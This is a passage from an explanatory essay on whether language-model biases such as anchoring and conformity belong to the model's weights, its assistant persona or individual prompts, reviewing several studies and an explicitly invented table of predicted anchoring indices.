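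Another way to look for a stable disposition is to study how training affects bias. *CogBias* cites a 2024 study in which Itzhak and colleagues found that instruction tuning, a form of post-training on example requests and answers, strengthened some biases. In *Planted in Pretraining, Swayed by Finetuning* (2025), Itzhak, Belinkov and Stanovsky asked whether a finished model's biases come mainly from instruction tuning or from the earlier training on text. They instruction-tuned OLMo-7B and T5-11B several times with different random seeds, then swapped the two models' instruction data.

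Models with the same pretraining had more similar bias patterns than models that shared only the instruction data, the opposite of what we would expect if the instruction data determined the biases. Random seeds caused some variation, but not enough to hide this difference. This is good evidence that some biases arise before instruction tuning, at least in these two small models. Current assistants go through much more post-training, so it may now have more influence on their biases.

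### The model, the character or the prompt

A model's bias could be any of three things. It could be a trait of the model, which its weights produce in every role it plays. It could be a trait of the assistant, the character that post-training teaches the model to play by default. Or it could be an effect of the individual prompt and not a general disposition.

The assistant character should be considered separately from the model, because the same model can also write as a cautious accountant or a reckless gambler. Meyer and colleagues note that developers deliberately shape a model's behaviour in post-training and publish descriptions of its intended character. A bias could belong to that character and disappear when a system prompt assigns a different one.

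An experiment could distinguish between the three positions by testing every role with every wording. The table shows the anchoring indices each position might predict for an invented model.

| Position | Assistant, wording 1 | Assistant, wording 2 | Sceptical auditor, wording 1 | Sceptical auditor, wording 2 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Trait of the model | 0.40 | 0.38 | 0.39 | 0.41 |
| Trait of the assistant | 0.40 | 0.38 | 0.05 | 0.07 |
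| Pattern of each prompt | 0.40 | −0.05 | 0.10 | 0.55 |

A study with one prompt supplies only the evidence in the first column, which fits all three positions. A second wording tests whether the bias belongs to the prompt, but only a second role can show whether it belongs to the model or the assistant. A bias that belongs to the model should also usually be present in the base model, before post-training, while one that belongs to the assistant should appear or change during post-training.

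The work of Itzhak and colleagues supports the view that some biases are traits of the model. Bose's results give limited support to the same view of anchoring, because a sceptical persona barely reduced it, although the anchor was the only information about his invented quantities. The response habits that Meyer and colleagues measured are a stronger candidate for a trait of the model, because their direction and size were stable within each model, although less so between questionnaires and tasks. A preference for high numbers is a real disposition, even if it isn't the one the researcher hoped to measure.

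Other results fit the assistant position better. The same sceptical persona eliminated conformity in all three models Bose tested. Cheung and colleagues found a yes–no bias in the chat version of Llama 3.1 but not in its base version. However, a chat model's biases may not all belong to its character, because post-training could also change habits that remain when the model takes on another role. Testing the chat version in several roles would show which had happened.

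Jung and colleagues' results are a problem for both positions. If either the model or the assistant had a general tendency towards sexism that the questionnaire measured, the scores should have predicted how sexist the letters were, and they did not. Supporters of the assistant position could reply that post-training taught the assistant to reject sexist statements without changing how it writes letters. That may be true, but the questionnaire would then measure only whether the assistant rejects sexist statements, which is much narrower than a general tendency towards sexism.

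This brings them close to the prompt position, which much other evidence also supports. That position easily explains why reversing the options changes most of a small model's answers, why more than half of Llama 3.1 8B's scores changed with the content of an earlier message, and why Vaccaro could get almost any anchoring index by varying the specification. But in its pure form it does not easily explain the stable differences between models. If the answers reflected nothing general about a model, its profile on one set of questions would not help to identify it, and an earlier message would have changed the order of the models in the table of bias scores more than it did.

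The right position may therefore depend on the bias. On present evidence, response habits look most like traits of the model, conformity looks like part of a role, and many single-vignette results could be products of their prompts. Löhn and colleagues give a reason to be cautious about the first two. On some questions, a model's repeated answers vary as much as those of a human population, while on others it gives the same answer every time, as one person might, so it is not obvious that a single character produces both patterns.

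Which position is right affects how often a company has to test. If anchoring is a trait of the model, one careful set of tests covers every product that uses the same version. If it is a trait of the assistant, the company should repeat the tests whenever it gives the model a new role in the system prompt. If each prompt produces its own pattern, only tests on the company's own prompts and documents will be of much use.
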